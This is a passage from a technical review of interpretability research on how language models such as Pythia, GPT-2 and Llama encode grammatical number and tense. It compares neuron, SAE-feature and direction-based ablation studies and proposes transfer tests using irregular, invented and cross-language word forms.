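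Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, found a much smaller effect in 12-layer GPT-2 models they trained on English and one other language. They compared each unit's activation at the last token of the correct and incorrect sentences in BLiMP's English sentence pairs. For each type of error, they selected the 5% of units in each attention and MLP component that were most reliably more active on the correct sentence. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy by about 3%, while setting random units to zero lowered it by less than 1%.

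When the researchers instead ablated coordinates of each layer's whole output, the chosen ones did no more damage than random ones. But when they put a translation of the sentence into the other language in front of it, the units that responded to correct grammar were mostly in the last layers, and ablating the chosen coordinates lowered accuracy by nearly 5%. The researchers attribute the difference to self-repair. Later layers can compensate for damage in the middle of the network, but few layers are left to compensate for damage near the end. If they are right, the drop of 3% understates what the units normally contribute.

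Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, tested SAE features in six models, including GPT-2 small. They looked for SAE features that detect grammatical errors and make the model assign a lower probability to the sentence. After selecting those that were more active on BLiMP's incorrect sentences than on its correct ones, they set them to zero and applied three criteria:

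- Incorrect sentences should become more probable, and by more than when random SAE features are removed.
- Correct sentences should hardly change.
- The preference should shift towards the incorrect sentences.

Most of BLiMP's 13 groups of errors met the first criterion in most of the models, but few met the others. Only one group, in GPT-2, met all three in the same layer with statistically significant results. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, removing 15 SAE features raised the log-probability of incorrect sentences by 0.26 on average, while removing random ones lowered it by 0.02. However, removing the 15 features also raised the log-probability of correct sentences by 0.23, so nearly nine-tenths of the effect was unrelated to the error.

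However, the third criterion is stricter than it sounds, because the paper's formula requires incorrect sentences to end up more probable on average than correct ones. Agreement between a determiner and a noun, as in "these books", failed this test in GPT-2 even though the ablation raised incorrect sentences by 0.19 and correct ones by only 0.05. For irregular verb forms, the increases were 0.08 and 0.02. These effects are more selective than the overall count suggests, but the researchers picked the best layer for each group of errors after seeing the results, which makes the effects look better. The study also does not show whether other units carry number or tense, since a model could represent the plural without a detector for plural errors.

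### What separates the three results

The number of disabled units does not explain the differences, since disabling 1.1% of the neurons had a large effect in Llama and disabling 5% of the units had a small one in the bilingual models. How the units were chosen probably matters more. Saki Norouzi and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated influence on the output, while Issam and colleagues and Hardy and Padó chose units by their activations, which may reflect information that the model doesn't use.

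The measures also differ in their sensitivity to general disturbance. In Llama, any change in the next word's part of speech counted, whatever its cause. Accuracy on sentence pairs is less sensitive, because a disturbance that affects both sentences equally doesn't change the model's preference between them. If an ablation raises one log-probability by 0.26 and the other by 0.23, the preference shifts by only 0.03 and will reverse in few pairs. Accuracy may also miss a specific effect if the model's original preference was strong. If the preference fell from 5 to 1, the logit difference would show the drop, but accuracy would stay the same.

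The three studies therefore don't contradict each other. In all of them, the chosen units had more effect than random ones, but only Hardy and Padó also checked sentences that should have stayed the same. The 41.2% in Llama could arise because the neurons are specific to grammar or because the model became worse at predicting words in general. Measuring Llama's perplexity on ordinary text after removing the 5,228 neurons would help decide between these explanations.

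## How many neurons carry a grammatical feature

Estimates of how many units a model needs for subject–verb agreement range from fewer than 20 to about 1,500. The models differ, but much of the variation comes from what researchers count as a unit and where in the network they measure.

### Neurons or SAE features

Some researchers hold that single neurons mix too many meanings to be useful units. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model, and only 5,203 of these explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activation. Researchers usually attribute the mixing to superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more things than its activations have dimensions, so several things have to share neurons. On this view, researchers need an SAE to separate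 the things that share neurons.

Early results on agreement seemed to support this. In Pythia-70M, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found that about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But according to Arora and colleagues, earlier studies of this kind took their "neurons" from the MLP's output, not from the activations inside it. *RelP* probably did the same, and the choice makes a large difference.

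The activation an SAE rebuilds also never quite matches the original, so circuit studies usually keep the difference as an extra unit called an error node. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, the model's performance broke down. The 100 SAE features therefore depend on error nodes that nobody has interpreted. The mismatch can also be large in big models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites an SAE with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. With the SAE's rebuilt activations in place, the model predicted text only as well as it had after a tenth of its training.

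A larger SAE may also split one broad feature into several narrow ones. For example, a plural feature might become separate features for people, animals and tools, so the count would depend on the SAE size the researcher chose. Braun and colleagues found such splitting in transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate an MLP's computation. The effect may be small for agreement, since Arora and colleagues found that an SAE with four times as many features gave circuits of about the same size in Gemma-2-2B.

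### Inside the MLP and at its output

An MLP computes the activations of its neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, each layer's MLP has 2,048 activations per token, and the resulting vector has 512 entries.

The activations inside the MLP have natural axes because the nonlinear function *g* acts on each coordinate separately. Arora and colleagues call these activations a privileged basis. No such function acts on the MLP's output, so one could rotate the residual stream and adjust the matrices that write to it and read from it, and the model would make the same predictions, though each coordinate would hold a different mixture.

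Suppose one neuron in Pythia-70M is active on plural nouns. It then adds a multiple of its output vector *w*_out to the residual stream, and most of the 512 numbers in that vector are nonzero. A researcher would find one unit when counting inside the MLP but hundreds of coordinates when counting at its output, each with a small part of the signal mixed with contributions from the layer's other 2,047 neurons.

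Arora and colleagues used the agreement benchmark to compare circuits measured inside the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, with circuits measured at the MLP outputs. At similar levels of faithfulness, the circuits inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller. The ratio was the same in Gemma-2-2B. Inside the MLPs, a few neurons had far higher attribution scores than the rest and accounted for most of the effect. The researchers suggest that the privileged basis explains this, but they did not test that hypothesis separately.

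### How RelP estimates a neuron's effect

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by switching to relevance patching (RelP). Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient, but it takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model.

The researcher first runs the prompt normally and records the attention weights, the number each normalisation step divides by, and the factor by which each activation function multiplies its input. The backward pass then treats these as constants. In GPT-2 or Pythia, this leaves only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, for which a gradient gives exact effects.

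GELU shows why this helps. It turns an input of −0.75 into −0.17, which means multiplying it by 0.227. But the curve is almost flat there, with a slope of about 0.001. Compared with an input of zero, the two methods estimate the effect of this input as

ordinary gradient: −0.75 × 0.001 ≈ −0.001

RelP: −0.75 × 0.227 ≈ −0.17

RelP gives the right answer, and the ordinary gradient misses nearly all of the effect.

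RelP needs one more rule for Llama's MLPs because they multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. For the product 3 × 4 = 12, each number times its gradient is 12, so the two shares would add up to 24 instead of 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient at these multiplications.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates against real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention. For grammatical agreement in Pythia-70M, the circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found using integrated gradients with ten steps, and finding them took much less computation.

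Using RelP, Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama-3.1-8B with about 200 of its more than 450,000 neurons. However, they count the same neuron at two tokens as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. The score covers only the MLPs. The test leaves the attention heads intact, and the model needs them to carry grammatical number from the subject to the verb.

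### What the number neurons respond to

For prompts like "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons in a circuit of 500 units. The table lists five of them, with layers counted from 0. The scores estimate how much each neuron contributes to the preference for the correct verb.

| Neuron | Token and score | Text with the strongest activations |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, 4140 | subject 0.112, preposition 0.039 | plural words in several languages, such as "EVs" |
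| Layer 19, 12056 | subject 0.151, preposition 0.037, last noun 0.091 | negative on English plural subjects such as "they"; positive on some Spanish and Portuguese plural verbs |
| Layer 29, 10537 | last noun 0.357 | words just before a form of "be", in several languages |
| Layer 30, 11158 | last noun 0.516 | positive on "it"; negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns |
| Layer 30, 13476 | last noun 0.268 | positive at the end of phrases like "Bagby and Nimer"; negative on plural forms in other languages |

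At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons are generally in the middle layers and respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. At "cars", the highest-scoring neurons are in the last few layers and affect the form of the coming verb. This matches the division between input-side and output-side units.

The first two neurons seem to respond to more than the ending "-s", because one is active on the Russian plural "sinimi" and the other on "they". This evidence comes from lists of top-activating examples, which can't show how either neuron behaves on ordinary text.

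The table also shows that a small circuit need not consist of neurons with simple meanings. Neuron 11158 in layer 30 has the highest score, but it combines the English "it" with a mixed group of Russian words. The figure of 200 measures how few neurons are enough for one task, not whether each has a single meaning across all text. People who favour SAEs are mostly concerned with the second question.

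Some researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, also argue that individual neurons can be interpreted. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* summarises two of their 2026 studies. Nick Cammarata proposes that many neurons look polysemantic only because they generalise across related patterns. Curt Tigges and colleagues report that short descriptions can predict the strong activations of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

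### Finding groups of neurons without labels

The studies of agreement start from a task that linguists defined. The community study, also from Goodfire, first searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that often work together, then examined what those groups do.

The researchers ran 10 million prompts through the model. At the last token of each, they multiplied every neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the most likely next word, and kept the five neurons with the largest results in each layer. They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together in these lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. An algorithm divided this network of links into tightly connected groups of up to 128 neurons, called communities.

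Each group was then given three tests on new prompts. The tests measured KL divergence, which is zero if the next-word probabilities stay the same and grows as they move away from their original values.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Group necessity | the group | at least 0.7 |
| Group sufficiency | all MLP neurons outside the group | at most 0.2 |
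| Layer necessity | all MLP neurons, including the group | at least 0.7 |

In the last two tests, the researchers kept a few neurons active that matter for a large share of all prompts. Without the layer test, any group would count as sufficient if the chosen layers had no effect on the prediction, because removing the other neurons would change nothing.

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests for at least one layer. Randomly shuffled groups did so on about 3%. Of the groups that an AI model classified, only 2.9% were labeled grammatical, but these covered 15.3% of the prompts that the classified groups explained.

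A smaller version of the search, with 1 million prompts, compared ways of choosing the neurons. Choosing them by activation multiplied by gradient gave 9.9% coverage, while activation alone gave 2.7%, slightly worse than the shuffled groups. This is more evidence that the most active neurons are often not the ones that affect the prediction.

### The plural "-s" and "there is"

One of the groups has nine neurons, spread across each of the first seven layers (0 to 6), and the researchers describe it as detecting the plural "-s". After "Finally, some NGOs", the model's most likely next word was "are", with a probability of 0.13. Without the nine neurons, it was "leaders", at 0.53. The model continued the text as if it read "some NGO", as in "some NGO leaders". The effect is quite specific, because the noun still influences the prediction and only its ending seems to be lost.

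The study reports no test of these nine neurons on "children" or "sheep", so they may track the ending "-s" rather than plural number. Removing them after "the children" should make "is" more likely relative to "are" if they carry number, but should make little difference if they only detect the ending. "These sheep", "bus" and "runs" would also be useful tests. Until someone runs such tests, "plural -s detector" is a fairer name for the group than "plural detector".

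It is also unclear how many regular plurals depend on these neurons. The researchers tested the plural neurons only on prompts where at least one of them was already among the most influential neurons. For a different group, which makes words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an", they also drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without this condition.

A second group of nine neurons, each in a different layer from the first to layer 29, helps the model choose between "is" and "are" after "there". After "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", the model gave "are" a probability of nearly 1. Without the group, the most likely next word was "is", at 0.65. The effect is on the output side, since "there" has no number of its own. The finding covers only this construction, so the group may play no part in "the dogs are".

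### Why removing one neuron may show nothing

The members of a group can often replace each other. The study's most detailed results are for the "an" group, which has six neurons, one in each of six layers. The researchers tried every combination of the six while keeping the other MLP neurons in those layers switched off, except for the few they always left on.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence |
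|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 14 only | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is by far the most useful one to keep by itself, but removing it from the full group of six changes almost nothing. A researcher who switched off one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six mattered. Testing each of Pythia-70M's 12,288 neurons separately could miss a whole group for the same reason. The size of a group can also overstate how many neurons the model needs. Six are sufficient here, but two do nearly as well.

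Some groups of neurons are more redundant than others. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. For the plural "-s" group, the study's plot highlights the combinations that keep both neuron 6144 in layer 0 and neuron 6746 in layer 1, which suggests that these two account for much of the group's effect. For the "there is" group, the plot highlights one neuron in layer 19.

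### Counts in smaller models

Llama-3.1-8B has more than 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, so these counts may not hold for small models. In the closest replication, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-1B and ten copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random starting weights, using prompts such as "The guard near the doctors". Like Arora and colleagues, they measured neurons inside the MLPs and ranked them with RelP.

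For each saved stage of training, they estimated how many neurons at the subject were enough to pass two tests. In the first, replacing the neurons' activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. In the second, replacing them with the activations from the sentence with the other subject had to shift the model's preference at least halfway to the other verb form.

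The number of neurons that carry agreement can halve or double during training while the model's behaviour hardly changes. Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when its accuracy was 99.0%, but the number of neurons was about 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were also in the set of 42, and 20 of them were in the set of 41. In most copies of Pythia-410M, the number fell during early training and then levelled off.

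Yao and colleagues then built a smaller circuit for the fully trained Pythia-1B, partly by hand. It has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and eight act at the last word of the prompt, in layers 14 and 15. The attention head, in layer 13, carries the information from the subject to the last word.

Ablating the circuit reduced the average logit difference in favour of the correct verb from 3.48 to 0.76, a fall of 78%. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from the partner sentence changed the difference to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to a full reversal (−3.48). Using the same head with every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raised both percentages by only five points. The circuit also worked on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, where the percentages were 73% and 82%. It failed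 when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", so the eight output-side neurons may depend on the last word being a noun.

The 18 neurons are only part of the mechanism, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. They left out the MLP in layer 0 because ablating it damages the model in general, and they suspect that this MLP builds the representation of number. In Llama, the plural "-s" group also begins in layer 0. The ten neurons at the subject may therefore mainly strengthen and pass on a signal that other neurons compute.

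These ten neurons are strongly active on plural subjects. On singular subjects they are only weakly active, about as much as on words that are not nouns. The study used 16 original subjects, such as "guard" and "doctor", and checked the circuit on 13 new ones, such as "lawyer" and "nurse". All 29 form their plural with "-s", so the results show that the neurons generalise to new regular nouns, but not whether they respond to irregular plurals such as "men".

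The count of 1,500 neurons for Pythia-70M probably comes from component outputs, so it isn't comparable with the 18 in Pythia-1B or the 200 in Llama. The thresholds also differ, and a circuit that has to reproduce half of an effect can be much smaller than one that has to reproduce nearly all of it.

### Directions and parameter components

For the attention head in Pythia-1B, we can count directions instead of neurons. The head outputs 256 numbers, and Yao and colleagues used a trained method to find the single direction in that 256-dimensional space that best controls agreement. Swapping the value along that direction moved the model 71% of the way to the other verb form, compared with 68% for swapping the head's whole output. Swapping the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. Several neurons therefore contribute to a signal that lies along one direction.

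Braun and colleagues build their units from directions like this, and they take them from the model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, plus a small remainder:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + ...

Each term reads the input along one direction *v* and writes along another direction *u*. The researchers trained the terms so that only a few would be needed at any token and the others could be switched off in any combination, even one chosen to do the most damage, without changing the output. This condition discourages splitting, because a narrow, redundant term would spoil the output whenever it was left on by mistake. When the researchers allowed more terms, the number in use stayed about the same.

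The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, close to Pythia-70M in size. It used about 10,000 terms in all and an average of 205 at each token. With the unneeded terms switched off, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on how they were switched off.

One pair of terms in layer 1 attention links verbs such as "is" and "are" to an earlier "there", "here" or "it". The query term works mainly through two heads, so a search restricted to single heads would find only part of it. Another pair links the verb to "it", sometimes even when the "it" belongs to an unrelated earlier sentence, so this pair seems to respond to the two words more than to the construction. Both pairs act at a verb already in the text, so they can't determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there".

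## Checking a result on other word forms and other languages

Testing neurons on irregular verbs can show whether they detect past tense or only the ending "-ed", but the test is much stricter if irregular verbs were not used to choose the neurons. A researcher should choose the neurons using regular verbs such as "walked" and "jumped", then test them on "sang" and "ran". A search that included irregular verbs might return ten neurons, of which six detect "-ed", three detect "was" and one detects "said". Together, these neurons would do well on most past-tense verbs even though none of them detects past tense in general.

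The same procedure works with other pairs of word forms. The table lists five versions, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Units found with | Then tested on | Detector of word form | Detector of grammatical meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| walked, jumped | sang, ran | off | on |
| dogs, cars | these sheep, this sheep | same on both | on only for "these sheep" |
| real plural nouns | an invented plural with no spelling | off | on |
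| "-s" on nouns (dogs) | "-s" on verbs (runs) | on | off |
| English plural subjects | Russian plural subjects | off | on |

In the fourth row, a plural detector has to stay off, because "runs" goes with a singular subject. In every row, a failure counts against the neurons only if the model handles the new forms correctly.

### From regular to irregular forms

In Pythia-1B, detectors of particular word forms seem to give way to broader ones during training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained a crosscoder on the model's middle layer. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one set of features for several checkpoints at once. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to subject–verb agreement at three checkpoints, taken at 1 billion training tokens, at 4 billion and at the end of training. One influential feature detected the token "-ans", as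 in "vans". The 1-billion-token checkpoint accounted for 53% of its total effect across the three checkpoints, and the final one for 15%. Another feature detected plural nouns for people, such as "students", "bloggers" and "people". Its share was 2% at 1 billion tokens and 68% at 4 billion.

Since "people" has no "-s", the second feature probably doesn't depend on the ending. But its label comes from reading the text that activated it most, and it covers only one kind of noun. A proper transfer test would choose features using regular plurals alone, then ablate them in sentences with "men" or "children". BLiMP could supply the sentences, since it has agreement examples with both regular and irregular plural subjects.

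Yao and colleagues tested their circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B on new sentence structures, but kept the surface marker the same. They had found the circuit in sentences like "The key to the cabinet". Ablating it removed 76% to 86% of the preference for the correct verb when a relative clause separated the subject from the verb. It removed 67% when nothing separated them, so the circuit isn't tied to one sentence pattern.

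### Plurals with no marker

"Sheep" allows a stricter test than "men" because only the context shows its number. A number neuron found with "dogs" should be active at "sheep" after plural cues such as "these" and "many", and inactive after "this". A failure is harder to interpret, because attention can copy the number directly from "these" to the position before the verb, so the model may choose the correct verb form without marking "sheep" as plural.

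Agreement errors offer another way to study forms with two functions. In "The key to the cabinets are rusty", the verb wrongly agrees with "cabinets", an error that psycholinguists call agreement attraction. In some languages, people make more of these errors when the nearby noun has a form that could also be a subject. In *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, Turk and Neu (2026) looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small and similar models of German, Russian and Turkish. They measured how much the surprisal (negative log-probability) of the wrong plural verb changed when a singular noun near the subject became plural. A larger fall means stronger attraction.

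| Language | Ambiguous case form | Unambiguous case form | Errors people make |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.01 | −0.54 | more with ambiguous forms |
| German | −0.60 | −0.66 | more with ambiguous forms |
| Russian | −0.54 | −0.04 | more with ambiguous forms |
| Turkish | −0.59 | −0.69 | no clear difference |

Case marks a noun's role in the sentence, as in "I" and "me". In the English example "The statue in the elves' gardens", the ambiguous form is "gardens", which could be a subject in another sentence, and the unambiguous form is the possessive "elves'". GPT-2 small matches people, but "gardens" is also closer to the verb, which may explain part of the difference between the two forms. The German model did not show the contrast that people show. Like people, the Turkish model showed no contrast, but the standard errors (1.23 and 0.85) are larger than the effects.

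Most of this ambiguity concerns case. For number, the most useful example is the Russian "večerinki". After "dlja" ("for") it is singular ("for a party"), but it looks the same as the subject plural ("parties"). People make more errors after this false plural than after the real plural "večerinok", as expected if they were responding to word form. In the Russian model, the two had almost the same effect, differing by 0.04. Turk and Neu suggest that language models rely more on the context, which makes clear that the noun is singular.

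But equal effects could also mean that both nouns mislead the model to the same degree. One could test this by adding nouns like "stola" ("of a table"), a singular that doesn't look like the subject plural "stoly". The study did not include a search for the neurons involved, though its sentences would suit one. A neuron that is active on "večerinki" after "dlja", but not on "stola", is responding to the word's form.

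### Invented words

An irregular noun like "men" is frequent, so a model may have memorised its behaviour separately. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) illustrates this problem in small networks trained only to inflect Spanish verbs. The study raised the share of verbs with a particular irregular stem pattern in the training data from 10% to 90%. This helped on real verbs, but accuracy on the stems of 15 invented verbs fell, for example from 48–49% to 37–42% in two of the five network types. Success with real irregular forms can therefore overstate how well a network has generalised.

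Psychologists have long studied children with invented words, as in the "wug test", where a child sees a picture of one wug, then of two, and has to supply the plural. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) gave language models a similar task with 30 invented nouns in each of four languages, made by changing the first consonant of real nouns. This tests whether a model can apply a rule to a new word, but "wugs" still ends in "-s", so a neuron that detects the ending would be active on it.

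Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, removed the spelling altogether. They used the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, which reads text and images. They added two new tokens to the vocabulary, one for "wug" and one for "wugs", with random embeddings and no letters. They then trained only these two embeddings, using 15 examples of each word. In one condition, the text showed whether the word was singular or plural, as in "The wugs shook their tails". In the other, the captions were identical apart from the new word, and only the picture showed whether there was one creature or several.

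In both conditions, the models chose the correct verb more often than chance, even with three other nouns between subject and verb, though less often than with real nouns. To see what had changed, Studdiford and Misra averaged the embeddings of 500 singular nouns and 500 plural ones, and measured how far each new embedding had moved along the line between the averages:

movement = (final embedding − initial embedding) · *d*

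where *d* is a vector of length 1 pointing from the plural average to the singular one. In the smaller model, the singular word moved by 0.088 and the plural by −0.051 after training on text. After training on pictures, the figures were 0.164 and −0.118. All four movements were in the right direction.

The researchers searched for the agreement mechanism before adding the invented nouns, which is the most relevant part of the work for locating number. Using four methods on real nouns, they found directions and sets of activations that controlled agreement. They then applied the same interventions to sentences with the invented nouns and measured how far the logit difference moved towards the other verb form.

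The average effect was generally above zero for all four methods, and it did not differ significantly between words learned from text and words learned from pictures. An average above zero means that the intervention pushed the verb in the right direction on average, but did not necessarily reverse the choice every time. A mechanism that depended on the letters "-s" could not have had this effect.

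The picture condition may be less demanding than it sounds. Both models use the same vector for a word when it is an input and when they predict it. A picture of several creatures presumably makes the model assign more probability to plural nouns, so training moves the new word's vector towards those of existing plurals. The model then uses that vector when the word appears as input, and may not need to work out in any other way whether the word is singular or plural.

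It would also help to know whether the trained vectors ended up close to a particular noun such as "creatures". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports a similar check on 500 invented words, built directly as vectors to test the choice between "a" and "an". In Llama 3.2, their average similarity to the nearest existing word was 0.23, compared with 0.68 for real words, so they were not near-copies. The same check would work for grammatical number.

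### The "-s" of "dogs" and the "-s" of "runs"

Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, compared the two endings in Wav2Vec, a model trained on recorded speech. They tested whether the difference between two word vectors could inflect a third word:

"shirts" − "shirt" + "cheese" ≈ "cheeses"

They ranked the 334,008 spoken words in their recordings by how close each was to the result. The correct word would rank first if the method worked perfectly, and about 94,000th by chance. They ran the test on Wav2Vec's own vectors and on the output of a linear probe trained to tell words apart. They used nouns and verbs whose "-s" form belongs to only one part of speech, such as "daughters" and "owns".

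The probe's vectors hardly distinguished plural nouns from singular verbs. Using a noun pair to inflect a verb, or the reverse, worsened the correct word's average rank by 7.1 places, compared with 34.7 in Wav2Vec itself. The researchers also tried false friends like "though" and "those", which differ by the same sound as a noun and its plural but are not forms of one word. When they used noun pairs as the starting point, the correct word's average rank was 1 for real plurals and 8.4 for false friends, which is still extremely close to the top. When the choice was between "bays" and "base", the vectors strongly favoured "bays", which follows the English rule for pronouncing the ending.

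The direction worked for new nouns and for all three pronunciations of the ending, as in "daughters", "lips" and "cheeses". Anyone who had tested it only on nouns could have mistaken it for a plural direction, when it mainly followed a regular sound pattern.

The design transfers easily to text models. A researcher could compute the direction from "dog" to "dogs" and test it on "man" and "men", on "own" and "owns", and on false plurals such as "new" and "news". A plural direction should work only for "man" and "men". The results might well differ from those for speech, since Pythia receives token IDs, which don't show that "dogs" and "owns" end alike. A language model also needs grammatical number to predict the next verb, while Gauthier and colleagues' probe only had to recognise words. Vector arithmetic doesn't show what a model uses, so the researcher would then have to test that with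 patching.

### From one language to another

If a unit found in English also controls agreement in a language with different endings, it is unlikely to depend on an English surface marker. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) gave an early demonstration in Gemma 2B. Across 50 English sentences, the output of one attention head varied mainly along a single direction, which separated singular from plural subjects. Adding this direction to the head's output in Spanish sentences made the model switch from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it did the opposite. Apart from verbs, the words the model predicted as most likely stayed mostly the same.

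Spanish is a fairly easy test for nouns, because its plurals also end in "-s" ("ingenieros"). Its verb endings differ more from English, as in "eran" for "were". The same head also fed a neuron that raised the scores of "are" and "were" when its value was positive, and of "is" and "was" when it was negative. The neuron was less consistent in other languages, where negative values also raised the scores of some plural forms, including the Spanish "continúan".

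Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, extended the search to 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each language and grammatical category, they trained a probe on the middle layer and found the 32 SAE features that most influenced it. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

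They then ablated every feature that was among the top 32 in at least two languages. In Llama, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so the probes rely mostly on a few widely shared features. These figures measure only the probes. To test the model's own choice of words, Brinkmann and colleagues amplified single features during translation. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the output, but it sometimes failed or produced nonsense, and some features that mattered to a probe had much less effect on the text.

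### Translation pairs and shared tokens

Counting the features that languages share is not enough to show that a model represents abstract grammar, because the sharing may have other causes. A multilingual model may have learned that the Italian "è" and "sono" translate "is" and "are", so a direction that changes the English verb also changes the Italian one. Languages may also share features because they share tokens. For example, Bayazit and colleagues found that in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, most of the features that Hindi shared with other languages in their agreement tests detected punctuation or brackets.

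Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, trained a direction to control grammatical number in one language, using pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", and tested whether it also worked in others. They used four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters and twelve languages, including Russian, Bulgarian and Farsi. As a control, they measured whether the same intervention also shifted the probabilities of unrelated words such as "dog" and "give". Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than this control.

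To test whether the directions were tied to particular verbs, the researchers replaced "is" and "are" with "has" and "have", and made similar changes in the other languages. The directions still transferred. Most of the new verbs are translations of each other, but the Bulgarian ones mean "can", which doesn't match either English pair. This is evidence that the directions don't simply reflect a list of translations, although the published averages combine Bulgarian with the other languages.

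Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation either, because transfer between languages with different scripts was also above the control. Boguraev and colleagues also found more transfer between languages with similar grammar, and argue that translation alone wouldn't produce this pattern. This argument is weaker, because they also found that languages with similar grammar tend to share more tokens and more related words, which may make it easier for a model to match words between them. An invented noun taught only in English would be a cleaner test, because the model couldn't have memorised a translation of it.

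### Which checks have reached small models

The next table gives the smallest model in which these studies ran something close to each check.

| Check | Smallest model | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Regular to irregular | Pythia-1B (Bayazit and colleagues) | labels of features, with no test on held-out irregular forms |
| Forms with two functions | GPT-2 small (Turk and Neu) | the model's output only |
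| Invented words | Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters (Studdiford and Misra) | interventions found with real nouns |
| "-s" on nouns and verbs | Wav2Vec, a speech model (Gauthier and colleagues) | vector arithmetic |
| Between languages | Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters (Boguraev and colleagues) | interventions found in another language |

None of these studies tested units from Pythia-70M or GPT-2 small on a different surface marker. The strongest causal evidence comes from models at least ten times as large, and it concerns grammatical number much more than tense.

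The test on irregular plurals would take little compute on Pythia-70M. The invented-word test is also feasible, because adding a word means training only 512 values in the input table, and these can be learned from text that shows whether the word is singular or plural. The same test would work for tense, with one new token for an invented verb's past form and another for its present. Pythia-70M is poorly suited to testing transfer between languages because it was trained mostly on English text, so a failure might only mean that the model doesn't know Spanish.

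## Worked example: past tense in small and larger models

One of the few attempts to trace past tense through a very small model is the blog post on Pythia-70M whose prompts have already served as examples. Its author wanted prompts that leave the model no choice of tense, found them tricky to write, and settled on pairs like this one:

- While the teacher was talking, the student
- While the teacher is talking, the student

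The author wrote ten pairs and scored each with the same 123 verbs, all single tokens in both tenses. The score is the average logit difference between the past and present forms.

### A thousand SAE features out of 590,000

The study uses 18 SAEs to cover all of Pythia-70M. Each of the six layers has one SAE for the attention output, one for the MLP output and one for the residual stream. Each SAE has 32,768 features, for a total of 589,824. As is usual in circuit studies, the author kept the error nodes.

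The author then ranked the features by attribution patching, kept the top *n*, and set the rest to the values they take when the prompt contains "is". This is a form of resample ablation in which the replacement always comes from the partner sentence. A faithfulness of 0 means the model behaves as if every feature had its "is" value, and 1 means it favours past forms as strongly as the intact model. Faithfulness rose from about 0 with 20 features to 1 with about 1,000, or 0.17% of the total.

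The 1,000 features pass on the difference between "was" and "is", but inflecting a verb may take many more. The two prompts differ in one word, so the ablated features still carry everything the prompts have in common, including that a verb is due after "student".

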